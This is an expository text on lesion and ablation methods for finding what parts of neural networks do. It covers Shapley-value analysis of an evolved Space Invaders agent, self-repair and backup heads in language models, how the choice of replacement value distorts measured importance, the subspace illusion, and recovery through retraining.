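Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, ran such a test on a network with 19 neurons and 51 connections. It plays *Space Invaders*, in which the player moves along the bottom of the screen, shoots at descending aliens and avoids their fire. Six of the neurons are outputs, one for each available action, and twelve are inputs. A separate network compresses each frame of the game into six numbers, and the inputs receive the numbers for two frames at once, because a single frame doesn't show which way a laser beam is travelling.

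Fakhar and Hilgetag used an evolutionary algorithm to find the wiring rather than designing it themselves. The algorithm started with randomly connected networks, repeatedly altered and recombined them, and kept those with the highest scores. The researchers ran it 32 times and chose the best network.

The agent averaged 337 points, compared with 148 for an agent that acts at random and about 1,652 for a human player. It was a weak player, but it had learned something. Its score fell to 175 when the researchers fed it noise instead of the game, and to 129 when they shuffled the strengths of its connections.

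They then removed one neuron at a time by cutting all its connections, and had each damaged network play 16 games in each of 512 trials. Input neurons −1 and −9 seemed to matter most. Removing most of the others made almost no difference, and removing neuron 4 or neuron −5 raised the score.

Next, they cut single connections. If neurons −1 and −9 were important because of what they send to other neurons, some of their outgoing connections should be important too, and those from −1 to 4 and from −9 to 2 were. But the most damaging cut was to the connection from neuron 0 back to itself. This was odd because removing neuron 0 and all 11 of its connections, including this one, had done no harm.

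### Why the smaller cut does more damage

Neuron 0 is the output for "no action". When it is more active than the other outputs, the agent does nothing. A strong input from neuron −4 raises its activity, and its inhibitory self-loop lowers it.

Neuron 0 competes with neuron 4, the output for an action that the intact agent often takes. Neuron 4 depends heavily on input neuron −1, whose activity tends to fall when that of neuron −4 rises. So just when neuron 0 receives a strong push, neuron 4 loses its support. In the intact network, the self-loop holds neuron 0 down and neuron 4 wins anyway. The effect of each cut follows:

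| What the researchers cut | What happens to neuron 0 | Play |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Neuron −4 excites it and the self-loop suppresses it | Normal |
| The self-loop | Neuron −4 excites it and nothing holds it back | The agent freezes and gets shot |
| The input from −4 | It has little excitation to suppress | Normal |
| Both | It has no self-loop but also lacks the strong input | Restored |
| All 11 connections | It loses the self-loop and the input together | Normal |

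Removing the whole of neuron 0 is harmless because it removes both the excitation from neuron −4 and the self-loop that counteracts it. This is the interference case from the two-unit system, with the self-loop as unit A and the input from neuron −4 as unit B. A researcher who removed only one connection at a time would conclude that the agent can't play properly without the self-loop, which is true only while neuron −4 still excites neuron 0.

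As Fakhar and Hilgetag remark, the arrangement is wasteful. The network evolved a second connection to cancel the troublesome input when it could have dropped that input.

### The Sprague effect

In 1966, James Sprague described a similar paradox in cats, now called the Sprague effect. A cat that has lost the visual cortex on one side of its brain can recover some of its vision after a second lesion, to the superior colliculus on the other side. The term also covers any other case in which a second lesion restores behaviour that the first disrupted.

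One theory attributes the effect to competition between two areas that inhibit each other. Damage to one lets the other dominate, and a second lesion restores the balance by weakening the dominant area. The *Space Invaders* network shows that competition and inhibition are enough to produce the effect. Its weights never changed, so the recovery can't come from healing or relearning. This doesn't prove the cat's brain works the same way, and Fakhar and Hilgetag allow that living brains may have other mechanisms.

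*Technical considerations of a game-theoretical approach for lesion symptom mapping* distinguishes this kind of recovery from a second paradox, in which a damaged system does better than an intact one. For example, removing neuron 4 improved the network's score, even though cutting that neuron's input from −1 made it worse. Someone who had tested only the connection might have called neuron 4 essential.

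### Sharing out the credit

Cutting the input from −4 by itself has no effect, so single lesions gave no reason to look at it. Fakhar and Hilgetag found it by removing many parts at once, in different combinations, and calculating a Shapley value for each part. Lloyd Shapley introduced this measure in game theory in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among its contributors.

Let *N* be the set of all *n* parts and let v(S) be the system's performance when only the parts in the set *S* are intact. Adding part *i* to that set changes performance by

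Δᵢ(S) = v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S).

The size of this change depends on which other parts are already there, so the Shapley value averages it over every order in which the parts could be added:

γᵢ = (1/n!) × Σ Δᵢ(Sᵢ(R)), summed over all n! orderings R,

where Sᵢ(R) is the set of parts that come before *i* in the ordering *R*. In other words, one starts with everything removed, restores the parts in a random order, and notes how much performance changes when part *i* comes back. The average over all orders is that part's value.

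Two interchangeable parts always get the same value, and a part that never makes a difference gets zero. The values add up to v(N) − v(∅), the difference between the intact system and one with everything removed. *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions* calls this property efficiency and compares it to three friends splitting a thirty-dollar bill with nothing left over. Losses from single lesions don't have this property, as the example of the two jointly necessary units showed.

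Fakhar and Hilgetag treat the values in the *Space Invaders* network as shares of its 337-point score, so a part with a value of 80 accounts for nearly a quarter of the score. This is strictly correct only if the network scores zero when every connection is cut.

The 51 connections have about 1.6 × 10⁶⁶ possible orderings, far too many to test, so Fakhar and Hilgetag averaged over 1,000 random orderings of the neurons and another 1,000 of the connections. This gives an unbiased estimate, and they found that drawing more orderings made little difference. The sampling still required testing about 70,000 combinations of lesions in 16 games each.

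The self-loop was the most valuable connection, and the input from −4 was the only one with a large negative value. When the self-loop is missing, restoring that input makes the agent freeze, which lowers the input's average contribution. The values alone did not show this mechanism, so Fakhar and Hilgetag used them to select a few neurons and then worked it out from those neurons' activity.

They also measured how far each single lesion disturbed the pattern of correlations among the neurons' activity. This disturbance bore no relation to the Shapley values, but the lesions that disturbed the pattern most also tended to lower the score most. That agreement seems to confirm that single lesions had found the important parts, but the reassurance is false. Both measurements came from removing one part at a time, so both missed effects that appear only when two parts are gone.

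Neuron 0 received the highest Shapley value, although the intact network plays just as well without it. When a part is restored in a random ordering, half of the others are still missing on average, so the value mostly describes how much a part matters in badly damaged networks. A use claim is about the intact network, which is only one of the many cases that the value averages over. The self-loop doesn't fully explain the neuron's high rank, because removing the neuron also removes the input that the loop has to cancel.

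### The same value for opposite systems

The average also doesn't distinguish a two-unit system in which either unit is enough for the behaviour from one that needs both. Suppose either unit is enough. If A is restored first, it raises performance from 0 to 1. If A is restored second, B has already brought the behaviour back and A adds nothing, so A's average is 0.5. Now suppose the behaviour needs both units. If A is restored first, it adds nothing, because B is still missing. If A is restored second, it adds 1. The average is again 0.5, and by symmetry B gets 0.5 in both systems.

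| How the system works | Value of A | Value of B | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent: each unit does half the work | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Redundancy: either unit suffices | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Joint necessity: the behaviour needs both | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1 |
| Interference: B disrupts the output and A cancels B | 0.5 | −0.5 | +1 |

The Shapley values alone don't distinguish the first three systems. If A has a value of 0.5, losing A could abolish the behaviour, halve it or leave it intact.

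The pairwise interaction provides what is missing. To calculate it, Fakhar and Hilgetag find the value of the pair treated as a single part, then subtract the value each member has when the other is removed. With only two units, the result equals the interaction I from the earlier formula. They call a positive result net synergy and a negative one net redundancy.

The interaction is +1 for both joint necessity and interference, and only the negative value of B distinguishes them, so researchers need both numbers. In the *Space Invaders* network, the self-loop and the input from −4 had the strongest synergy of any pair, even though one of them exists to undo the other rather than to cooperate with it in playing the game.

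Fakhar and Hilgetag found other pairs that met their definition of the Sprague effect, mostly among those with strong synergy. The number of such pairs is less certain, because they used 100 orderings per estimate instead of 1,000 to limit computation, and considered only interactions more than two standard deviations from the mean, a cut-off they describe as arbitrary.

### From evolved agents to worms and yeast

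The idea of combining many lesions in this way grew out of work on simple artificial agents. In *Who Does What?* (2000), Aharonov-Barki, Meilijson and Ruppin built a ten-neuron network designed to mislead methods for finding the important neurons. Single lesions missed three neurons that could substitute for one another. Ranking neurons by how closely their activity correlated with performance was no better, because it gave a high rank to a neuron that had no effect on performance.

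Their own method assigned each neuron a contribution *c* and predicted the performance of a damaged network from the sum of the contributions still intact:

predicted performance = f(c₁m₁ + c₂m₂ + … + cₙmₙ),

where *m* is 1 for an intact neuron and 0 for a removed one, and *f* is a curve that never falls as the sum rises. The method adjusts the contributions and the curve in turn until the predictions fit. After fitting 64 of the 1,024 possible combinations of lesions, it predicted the results of 230 test combinations almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.998.

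Aharonov-Barki and colleagues then tested the method on agents that had evolved to forage and navigate. They knew from earlier work that each agent had a "command neuron" that switched it between modes of behaviour, and the method gave that neuron a high contribution in all three agents they examined. It also gave the motor neurons almost no contribution in an agent that didn't use feedback from them, and a considerable one in two that did. A single sum of contributions could describe these agents, but it can't describe every network. If a behaviour needs either A and B or C and D, no set of contributions can make both of those pairs sufficient without also making A with C or B with D sufficient.

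Aharonov-Barki, Segev and colleagues (2003), in *Localization of Function via Lesion Analysis*, concluded that analyzing even simple neuronal systems requires lesioning several parts at once. Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues (2004), in *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks*, replaced the fitted contributions with Shapley values, which don't depend on such a curve.

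*Axiomatic scalable neurocontroller analysis via the Shapley value* notes that the early versions still required the network's performance under every combination of lesions, or at least an estimate of it. Biologists rarely have results for every combination. In *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments*, Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues (2005) analysed yeast with different combinations of five genes knocked out, and *C. elegans* worms in which a laser had destroyed different combinations of eight pairs of sensory neurons. They had results for 21 of the 32 gene combinations and 31 of the 256 neuron combinations, and trained a statistical model to predict the rest.

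In the worms, one pair of neurons, called ASE, contributed most to finding the source of an attractive chemical. Another pair, ASH, had a negative value, meaning that on average the worms would do better at this task without it. This makes sense because other experiments suggest that ASH helps worms avoid toxic chemicals. A negative value only means that the neurons hurt the behaviour that someone chose to score.

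In the yeast, the combinations showed that two of the genes still helped the cells survive ultraviolet light when a third gene, which encodes an enzyme that copies DNA, was missing. A ranking would not have shown this. Kaufman and colleagues inferred that at least one other such enzyme was probably involved, and named a candidate to test.

These conclusions depend on the predicted combinations as well as the measured ones. When Kaufman and colleagues held back one measured result at a time, their model explained about 80% of the variation for the yeast and 65% to 80% for the worms. They point out that errors in single predictions partly cancel out in the average, but this is true only if the model isn't biased. A model whose training data contains no Sprague effect is unlikely to predict one.

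### The cost in a large network

Researchers who work with artificial networks can measure any combination of parts, so their main constraint is computing time. *Technical considerations of a game-theoretical approach for lesion symptom mapping* describes the sampling method as suitable for networks of up to about 100 elements. Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025) went beyond that size in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* with Mixtral 8x7B, a language model with 256 subnetworks called experts. Sampling 1,000 orderings of 256 parts takes about 256,000 tests.

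An expert is also a large part, with millions of weights. Each ordering requires about as many tests as there are parts, so analyzing single neurons would take far longer. Measuring interactions between experts also takes longer than measuring experts one at a time, because 256 experts form 32,640 pairs, and each pair needs further estimates.

The sampled estimates can also be imprecise. If performance runs from 0 to 1, restoring one part can change it by anything from −1 to +1. That range is twice as wide as the range of the score, so the formula that gave 738 runs now gives about 2,950 orderings to guarantee a margin of five percentage points. That margin is much larger than the average value of 256 experts that share a total of 1, which is only 0.004. Most parts change performance far less than the worst case allows, so real estimates should be more precise than this guarantee. Even so,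 a sample that identifies the few most valuable experts may not rank the rest reliably.

Another extension, by Dixit and colleagues, calculates a unit's contribution to each part of an output, such as each pixel of an image, instead of to one overall score. This helps with the difficulty Jonas and Kording had with using whole games as behaviours, because two units with equal shares of the total may affect different parts of the image. It doesn't reveal redundancy or explain how a unit makes its contribution.

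Fakhar and Hilgetag still recommend single lesions, but for testing a stated hypothesis alongside other methods rather than for mapping which part does what. In the *Space Invaders* agent, for example, the hypothesis that the self-loop keeps the no-action neuron quiet predicts that cutting the loop will make the agent freeze, and that also cutting the input from −4 will make it move again. The hypothesis that the self-loop is for playing *Space Invaders* predicts only a lower score.

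## How trained networks respond when a component is replaced

In the *Space Invaders* network, cutting one connection did more damage than removing a whole neuron. In language models, by contrast, removing a component that clearly contributes to an answer often changes the answer surprisingly little, because components in later layers compensate. Researchers call this self-repair. It happens within a single forward pass, one run from input to output. No weights change, so it differs from an injured animal's recovery over hours or days.

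### Eight backup heads

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, came across self-repair while tracing how GPT-2 small completes the sentence about Mary and John. They scored the model by the gap between the two names' logits, which averaged 3.56 in favour of the right name. (A logit is the raw score a model gives a possible next token before converting the scores to probabilities.) Three heads, which the researchers named name movers, attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. When the researchers removed all three to check that they hadn't missed any similar heads, the gap shrank by only 5%.

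They then searched the damaged model and found the eight backups, which now had a strong direct influence on the output. Only four had closely resembled name movers before the ablation. Of the others, two had attended equally to both names, one had favoured "John", and one seemed to follow the subjects of clauses. Gong and colleagues later confirmed that ablating one head at a time would barely have distinguished the backups from other heads.

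Wang and colleagues' final circuit has 26 heads and produces 87% of the gap by itself. But removing some sets of heads affected the circuit and the whole model differently, by up to 3.09 logits, so the model evidently has components outside the circuit that contribute to the task. The researchers guessed that the backups came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so favors redundancy.

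### The Hydra effect

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) reports self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Chinchilla that was trained without dropout. Dropout therefore isn't required for self-repair, though it may still have encouraged the backups in GPT-2. The researchers used 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as the sport Honus Wagner played, and replaced the output of one layer at a time with that layer's output on other prompts.

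Researchers compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output raises the logit of the model's preferred token. The total effect is how much that logit falls when the layer is ablated and later layers respond. In most layers the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large, because an ablation should also harm the later layers that rely on the missing one.

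Two responses explained the difference. When the researchers ablated attention layer 18, for example, attention layer 20 raised the preferred token's logit more than before, which they named the Hydra effect. Late feed-forward layers, which normally lower that logit, also lowered it less after the ablation. In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

McGrath and colleagues illustrate the responses with a simple system whose output is y = x + f, where x is the component under test and f is a later one. If f = −x, the later component cancels x, so y is always zero and x never affects it. If f stays at zero until x is removed and then supplies the missing value, it is a backup. Setting x to zero leaves y unchanged in both systems, even though x affected y in the second. The backup masks that effect, as in the cases of preemption.

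### Noise, rescaling and erasure

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, moved from whole layers on factual prompts to single attention heads on ordinary text. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

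Self-repair occurred in several families of models, but it was incomplete on average and varied widely. When the same head was ablated, later components might offset almost none of the loss on one token but overcompensate on another, so that the ablated model did better on that token than the intact one.

Some of it came from a routine piece of arithmetic. Each component of a language model adds its output to a running total, the residual stream. Before the model turns this total into logits, a step called LayerNorm divides it by a measure of its size, S. Removing a head that agrees with the rest of the stream makes the total smaller, so dividing by the new size S′ magnifies what remains. The logit changes by

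Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × Δdirect effect.

Suppose the original logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then falls by only 0.21, because rescaling adds 0.30 and the loss of the head subtracts 0.51. The 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the head's contribution, even though no other component has changed to compensate. Rushing and Nanda estimate that LayerNorm offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect on the tokens where the head matters most, though they treat the number as a rough guide.

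Rushing and Nanda also traced the erasure that McGrath and colleagues had seen to small groups of neurons. Suppose a head adds *x* to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7*x*. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3*x*. In Llama-7B, a single neuron out of 11,008 in the last feed-forward layer often made up for a tenth or more of one head's contribution, but the neurons involved varied with the text. They concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation.

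They offered a speculative explanation for part of this compensation. Each layer may refine the model's current prediction, and a head that copies the name may also signal that the name has been copied. Without that head, the signal would be missing, so a later head would copy the name instead. In support, they gave the backup heads in GPT-2 small the input that the name movers normally receive, and the backup heads began copying names.

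### Ablation as a dose

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (October 2026), Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu argue that self-repair has one main explanation. On their account, the components that seem to compensate for the ablated one were already opposing it in the intact model, and the ablation merely releases this opposition. Earlier studies couldn't show this because an ablation tests only one altered value. At that value, a component that switches on when a signal disappears can look identical to one that always responds in proportion to the signal. Researchers have to vary the signal gradually to tell them apart.

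Ahmad and colleagues asked four models, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, whether statements were true or false. They paired each true statement with a false one that differed only in the claimed fact, and kept the pairs each model judged correctly, which left between 478 and 598 per model. They then measured the margin by subtracting the average logit of the wrong verdict words from that of the right ones.

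In each model, a "core" of one or two neurons had a large influence on the verdict. Giving the core the values it had on the partner statement reduced the margin by 53% to 57%. This swap reverses the core's signal. Removing the signal would move the core only half as far, so it would presumably reduce the margin by about half as much.

The dose λ measures how much of its normal signal the core still carries. Let *a* be its activation on the current prompt and *a′* its activation on the partner. Their midpoint is m = (a + a′)/2 and their difference is Δ = a′ − a. Setting the core to a value *v* gives it the dose

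λ = 2(m − v) / Δ.

At λ = +1 the core has its normal value, at 0 it favours neither verdict, and at −1 it has the value from the partner prompt.

At each dose, the researchers measured how much other directions in the network contributed to the verdict. Most of these were single neurons. They replaced a direction's value with the one it took on the partner prompt, where the core had the mirror-image dose, and recorded how far the margin fell. This fall is the direction's contribution E. A positive E means that the direction supports the right verdict, and a negative E means that it opposes it. Between λ = +1 and λ = −1, most of the results fell close to a straight line:

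E(λ) = own + γλ.

Here "own" is what the direction contributes regardless of the core's signal, and the slope γ is how strongly it responds to that signal. Ahmad and colleagues call a direction with a negative slope a counterweight and one with a positive slope a relay. Take a counterweight with own = 1 and γ = −3:

| Dose | Core's signal | Counterweight's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | Normal | −2 |
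| 0 | Removed | +1 |
| −1 | Reversed | +4 |

The neuron followed the same rule throughout, although the first two rows alone might suggest that its effect had reversed to preserve the verdict. One neuron in Gemma behaved similarly, opposing the verdict by 2.1 in the intact model and supporting it by 3.9 at the other end of the experiment.

Of the 81 directions that the core could influence, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, 52 of them counterweights and 16 relays. The researchers fitted a line for each direction to the results at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then tested the lines at the doses halfway between. The median error was 9% of a direction's range. Directions whose input weights aligned more closely with the core's output tended to have steeper slopes (rank correlation 0.73), which makes it less likely that the slopes are an artefact of the experiment, though the alignment doesn't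 indicate a slope's sign.

LayerNorm accounted for at most 4.5% of the response in the cases that Ahmad and colleagues checked, far less than Rushing and Nanda estimated. The two results may be compatible, because reversing a signal does not necessarily shrink the residual stream the way removing it does.

### How much the dose account explains

A network with fixed weights in some sense already contains any response it has to an ablation. It is more informative that the response is gradual and roughly linear, with no threshold at which a backup component becomes active.

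A negative slope doesn't establish that a direction opposed the answer in the intact model. If own = 1 and γ = −1, the direction contributes 0 at the normal dose (λ = +1) and 1 when the signal is gone. This direction obeys the law, but it is also an ordinary backup, idle until the primary component fails. It would also fit Rushing and Nanda's suggestion that later heads contribute less when the job is already done. Calling the direction a counterweight that opposed the answer requires a negative contribution at λ = +1 as well as a negative slope.

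Ahmad and colleagues repeated the test on GPT-2 small and the sentence about Mary and John. They varied the signal from two of the three name movers and examined ten heads in later layers. Seven followed the law, all with negative slopes. The steepest slope by far, −0.89, belonged to a head that earlier researchers had identified as suppressing the name the model is about to produce. The ten heads included seven backup heads, of which five had reliable slopes, none steeper than −0.13, and two barely responded. The original example of self-repair therefore fits the account fairly well, but mostly because of the one suppressing head.

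The main experiment covers one kind of verdict, given in a single token. The researchers also chose directions whose output weights promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity, so the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays is weak evidence about the rest of the network. The responses flatten beyond a dose of −1, and the line no longer fits them. The halfway doses lie inside the fitted range, where another smooth curve might have matched the responses as well. Ahmad and colleagues also accept that some components may be unaffected by the core in the intact model and respond only after an ablation. Their law would not describe these components.

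### What a replacement value delivers

The dose formula also shows that ordinary ablations can have quite different effects on a network. Suppose a unit's activation is 4 on a true statement and 0 on its false partner. On the true statement, m = 2 and Δ = −4. Setting the unit to zero gives λ = 2(2 − 0)/(−4) = −1, which is the full signal for the opposite verdict. If the unit's average over some larger dataset is 3, mean ablation gives λ = 2(2 − 3)/(−4) = +0.5, which leaves half of the normal signal.

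On the false statement, Δ = +4 and the signs reverse. Zero ablation gives λ = +1, so it changes nothing, while mean ablation gives −0.5. Setting the unit to any fixed value makes it identical on both statements, which removes the information that distinguishes them. But a researcher who tests only true statements will find that zero ablation shifts the unit four times as far as mean ablation does.

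To see how this affects measured importance, suppose the network's output simply equals the unit's activation, the two statements are equally common, and the loss is the squared difference between the ablated output and the intact one:

| Replacement value | Dose on the true statement | Dose on the false statement | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | −1 | +1 | 8 |
| Dataset mean of 3 | +0.5 | −0.5 | 5 |
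| Resampled from the two statements | +1 or −1 | +1 or −1 | 8 |
| Best constant, 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The unit's job is the same in every row, yet its apparent importance varies by a factor of two.

Mean ablation becomes erratic when the two activations in a prompt pair are close together. If they are 2.2 and 1.8 and the dataset mean is still 3, the dose on the first prompt is +5, so the ablation delivers five times the normal signal. Ahmad and colleagues found doses as large as 5.1 in their data. They also calculated the doses that mean ablation delivers to two name mover heads in GPT-2 small. The median was close to zero for both heads, but 40% of prompt pairs fell outside the range from −1 to +1 for one head, compared with 8% for the other.

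When a researcher resamples a component's value from a balanced set of prompts, about half the draws come from prompts with the same verdict and change little, while the rest come from prompts with the opposite verdict and reverse the signal. The researcher may then describe the average over many draws as the effect of removing the signal, although hardly any single draw removed it.

### Missing information and false information

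*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two ways a replacement can harm performance. Deletion removes information the network needed. Spoofing inserts information that is wrong for the current input or contradicts what the other components carry. Swapping the maze agent's channels is a clear case of spoofing, because the agent received the location of a different cheese rather than no location.

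When researchers talk about a component's importance, most mean the effect of deletion. To isolate that effect as far as possible, Li and Janson search for the constant value that does the least damage on the task when it replaces the component's output. This method, optimal ablation, can't cause more loss than zero, mean or resampling ablation. The expected loss from a random replacement unrelated to the input is the average of the losses from the constants it draws, and that average can't be lower than the loss from the best constant. If another method causes more loss, the excess must come from spoofing, because the best constant carries no information about the input either.

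Li and Janson compared the methods on GPT-2 small's attention heads and feed-forward layers, again using sentences like the one about Mary and John. For the median component, optimal ablation caused 11% of the loss that zero ablation did, 18% of the loss from resampling and 33% of the loss from mean ablation. Zero ablation therefore made a typical component look about nine times as important as optimal ablation did, and even mean ablation made it look three times as important.

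The choice of replacement value also changes which components look important. As a reference, Li and Janson replaced each head's value with its value on the same sentence with different names, which keeps most of the context intact. The ranking from optimal ablation correlated with this reference at 0.91, compared with 0.83 for mean ablation and resampling and 0.59 for zero ablation. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that when researchers zero everything outside a circuit, they have to include more components in it to maintain performance.

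Optimal ablation measures how well the network could perform without a component's information if the replacement value didn't mislead it. It doesn't solve self-repair, because a component with a good backup will still appear unimportant. Li and Janson acknowledge that some spoofing may remain, since every available value might mean something to the later layers.

With mean ablation, the result depends on which inputs are averaged. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names. In the original sentences one name always appears twice, so averaging over those would have preserved information about this repetition, which the model uses to find the answer.

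Features from a sparse autoencoder need another precaution. The autoencoder rebuilds the network's activity imperfectly, so a researcher who edits a feature and inserts the rebuilt activity also deletes everything the autoencoder missed. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* describes a simple correction. If *h* is the original activity, D is the matrix of feature directions, and the edit changes the feature values from *z* to *z′*, the researcher inserts

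h′ = h + D(z′ − z).

This adds only the intended change and leaves the autoencoder's error where it was.

### Values that the network never meets

Even the best constant in the example, 2, is off-distribution, because the unit is always either 0 or 4. Resampling avoids impossible values for a single unit but can create impossible combinations. If two units always carry the same signal, replacing one of them may produce a 0 beside a 4, which no input would cause. The later layers were not trained on such combinations, so they may not handle them sensibly.

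Rushing and Nanda suspect that some self-repair is a by-product of these unnatural conditions. For one head they examined closely, zero ablation shrank the scale of the residual stream on every token tested, while resampling shrank it on 91% of tokens. They suggest either avoiding zero ablation or holding the LayerNorm scale fixed while replacing the component.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) shows that many common interventions push a network's activity outside its normal range. This is harmless for some claims, for instance if the change doesn't affect later layers. But it can also activate hidden pathways, and the network may then produce the expected behaviour in a way it never normally would. The paper offers a training method that keeps altered activity closer to normal, but no general test for which changes are harmful. Such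 a test would be hard to validate because, as *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out, nobody knows which interventions on a real network succeed for the right reason.

### The subspace illusion

The earlier example of a pasted direction that worked through a normally inactive route comes from Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* They built a network that copies its input *x* to its output through three hidden units:

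h = (x, 0, x), and y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃.

Only unit 3 carries the signal from input to output. Unit 1 follows the input but has no connection to the output, and unit 2 could affect the output but is always zero.

Suppose the input is 1, and a researcher replaces the network's activity along one direction, an equal mixture of units 1 and 2, with its value for an input of 5. The hidden activity changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for an input of 5. The researcher might wrongly conclude that this direction carries the input to the output, when unit 3 carries it and still holds its old value of 1. The output changed because unit 1 differs between the two inputs, and replacing activity along the mixed direction turned part of that difference into activity in unit 2.

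Makelov and colleagues found a similar direction in GPT-2 small. They used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that replacing its value changes the model's answer as intended, and applied it to a feed-forward layer that contributes almost nothing to choosing between Mary and John. They measured how much of the logit gap between the names each replacement eliminated:

| What they replaced | Share of the gap eliminated |
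|---|---|
| The whole layer | −8% |
| The learned direction | 46.7% |
| The part of that direction with a connection to the output | 13.5% |
| The part with no connection to the output | 0% |

If the learned direction had carried the information, its connected part should have worked about as well alone. A direction learned in the residual stream passed a similar check. It eliminated 140.7% of the gap, so the model ranked the wrong name above the right one, and it still eliminated 127.5% after the correction. Makelov and colleagues therefore reject the assumption that a successful replacement has found the route the model normally uses, but not the method.

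Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, among others, dispute whether "illusion" is the right word. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that describing the small network's hidden layer with different axes makes the supposedly illusory direction the one that carries the signal. But they argue that doing this in a real model would mean mixing separate components, which is much harder to justify.

In the feed-forward layer, replacing one direction had a larger effect than replacing the whole layer. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove in *Whose Effect Is It?* that, for small changes, the effects of replacing perpendicular parts of an activation add up to the effect of replacing all of it. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the remaining parts change the output in the opposite direction. In the three-unit network, replacing the mixture of units 1 and 2 raises the output by 4. Replacing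 the perpendicular mixture (unit 1 minus unit 2) lowers it by 4, and replacing unit 3 raises it by 4, so replacing everything raises it by 4.

A search that rewards large effects will find parts of the network's activity whose effects the rest would cancel. On one movie-review task, directions learned this way had two to nearly five times the effect of changing the entire input, depending on the model. When Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the training goal, to match the effect the network itself produces, most of the excess disappeared. A researcher who has learned a "goal direction" in an agent can make the same comparison by replacing the whole layer's activity at the same point. If the direction has the larger effect, the excess is poor evidence that the agent uses the direction.

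### Retraining after an ablation

The weights stayed fixed in all of these experiments. If researchers retrain a damaged network, the lost ability often returns, sometimes along with the old mechanism. In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025), researchers damaged a language model's ability to compare numbers by training it on corrupted data. After they retrained it with three passes through the original data, the model could do the task again, and an attention head that had dropped out of the circuit had returned to its previous role. Because the damage came from training rather than ablation, the old weights may have survived well enough to make recovery easy. *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* (2024) reports that a model also relearned concepts after researchers removed them.

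An ablated component can regain its role only if retraining can change it, so researchers who want to know whether *other* parts can learn its job have to keep it disabled. *Bridging Brains and Models* (2025) aims for this kind of compensation in a simulation of speech therapy. The researchers disable some of a language model's expert subnetworks to imitate aphasia, then retrain the model on everyday dialogue and on exercises in grammar or meaning.

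Retraining only a network's output stage after an ablation tests whether the information survived in a form that stage could no longer use. *Cortico-cerebellar modularity as an architectural inductive bias for efficient temporal learning* (2026) describes such a test on a recurrent network with an added pathway modelled on the cerebellum. Disabling the pathway sharply reduced accuracy on two memory tasks. When the researchers retrained only the output stage, accuracy partly recovered on one task and stayed close to chance on most versions of the other. A mismatch with the output stage therefore can't explain most of the deficit.

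A system's score can also recover even though what it has learned has changed. *What should we forget?* (2025) reports that deleting a third of the entries in a computational model of memory lowered accuracy on those entries from 0.947 to chance (0.502). In a stable environment, further experience raised it to 0.939, and the model became indistinguishable from an undamaged copy given the same experience. In a changing environment, the damaged model learned the new conditions instead, so good performance did not mean that it had recovered what it lost. An undamaged copy is an equally useful control for a retrained agent. An untrained network given the same amount of training is useful too, because if it learns the task just as quickly, the ablated agent's recovery is not evidence about what survived the ablation.

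## Removing units and features from game-playing agents

An agent has to choose one action, so an ablation can make an action much less probable without changing what the agent does. The conclusions an ablation study can support therefore depend heavily on whether the researchers measured an action's probability, the agent's choice or the outcome of a whole game.

### One attention weight in a chess network

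Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that normally combines a neural network with an explicit search through future positions. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied its policy network without the search to find out whether the network itself looks ahead to future moves. Like GPT-2, the network is a transformer. It has 15 layers with 24 attention heads each. It processes each of the board's 64 squares as a language model processes a token, so researchers can alter its activity one square at a time.

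Jenner and colleagues began with 900,000 puzzles from the chess website Lichess, each with a single winning line of play. They kept a puzzle only if Leela gave each of the player's correct moves a probability of at least 50% and a much smaller chess network gave each at most 10%. This left about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved but that were hard to solve with simple rules of thumb. They count each player's turn as a move, so Leela makes the first and third moves and its opponent makes the second.

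For each puzzle they also found a slightly altered position, with one piece moved or one pawn added or removed, in which Leela no longer favoured the winning move. They chose alterations that barely affected the smaller network. They then copied Leela's activity at one square from the altered position into its run on the original. The main measure was the log odds of the correct first move, ln(p/(1 − p)), where *p* is its probability. In layer 10, copying the activity at the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. As a control, they took the largest effect in each puzzle among the 61 squares with no special role, which averaged 0.55.

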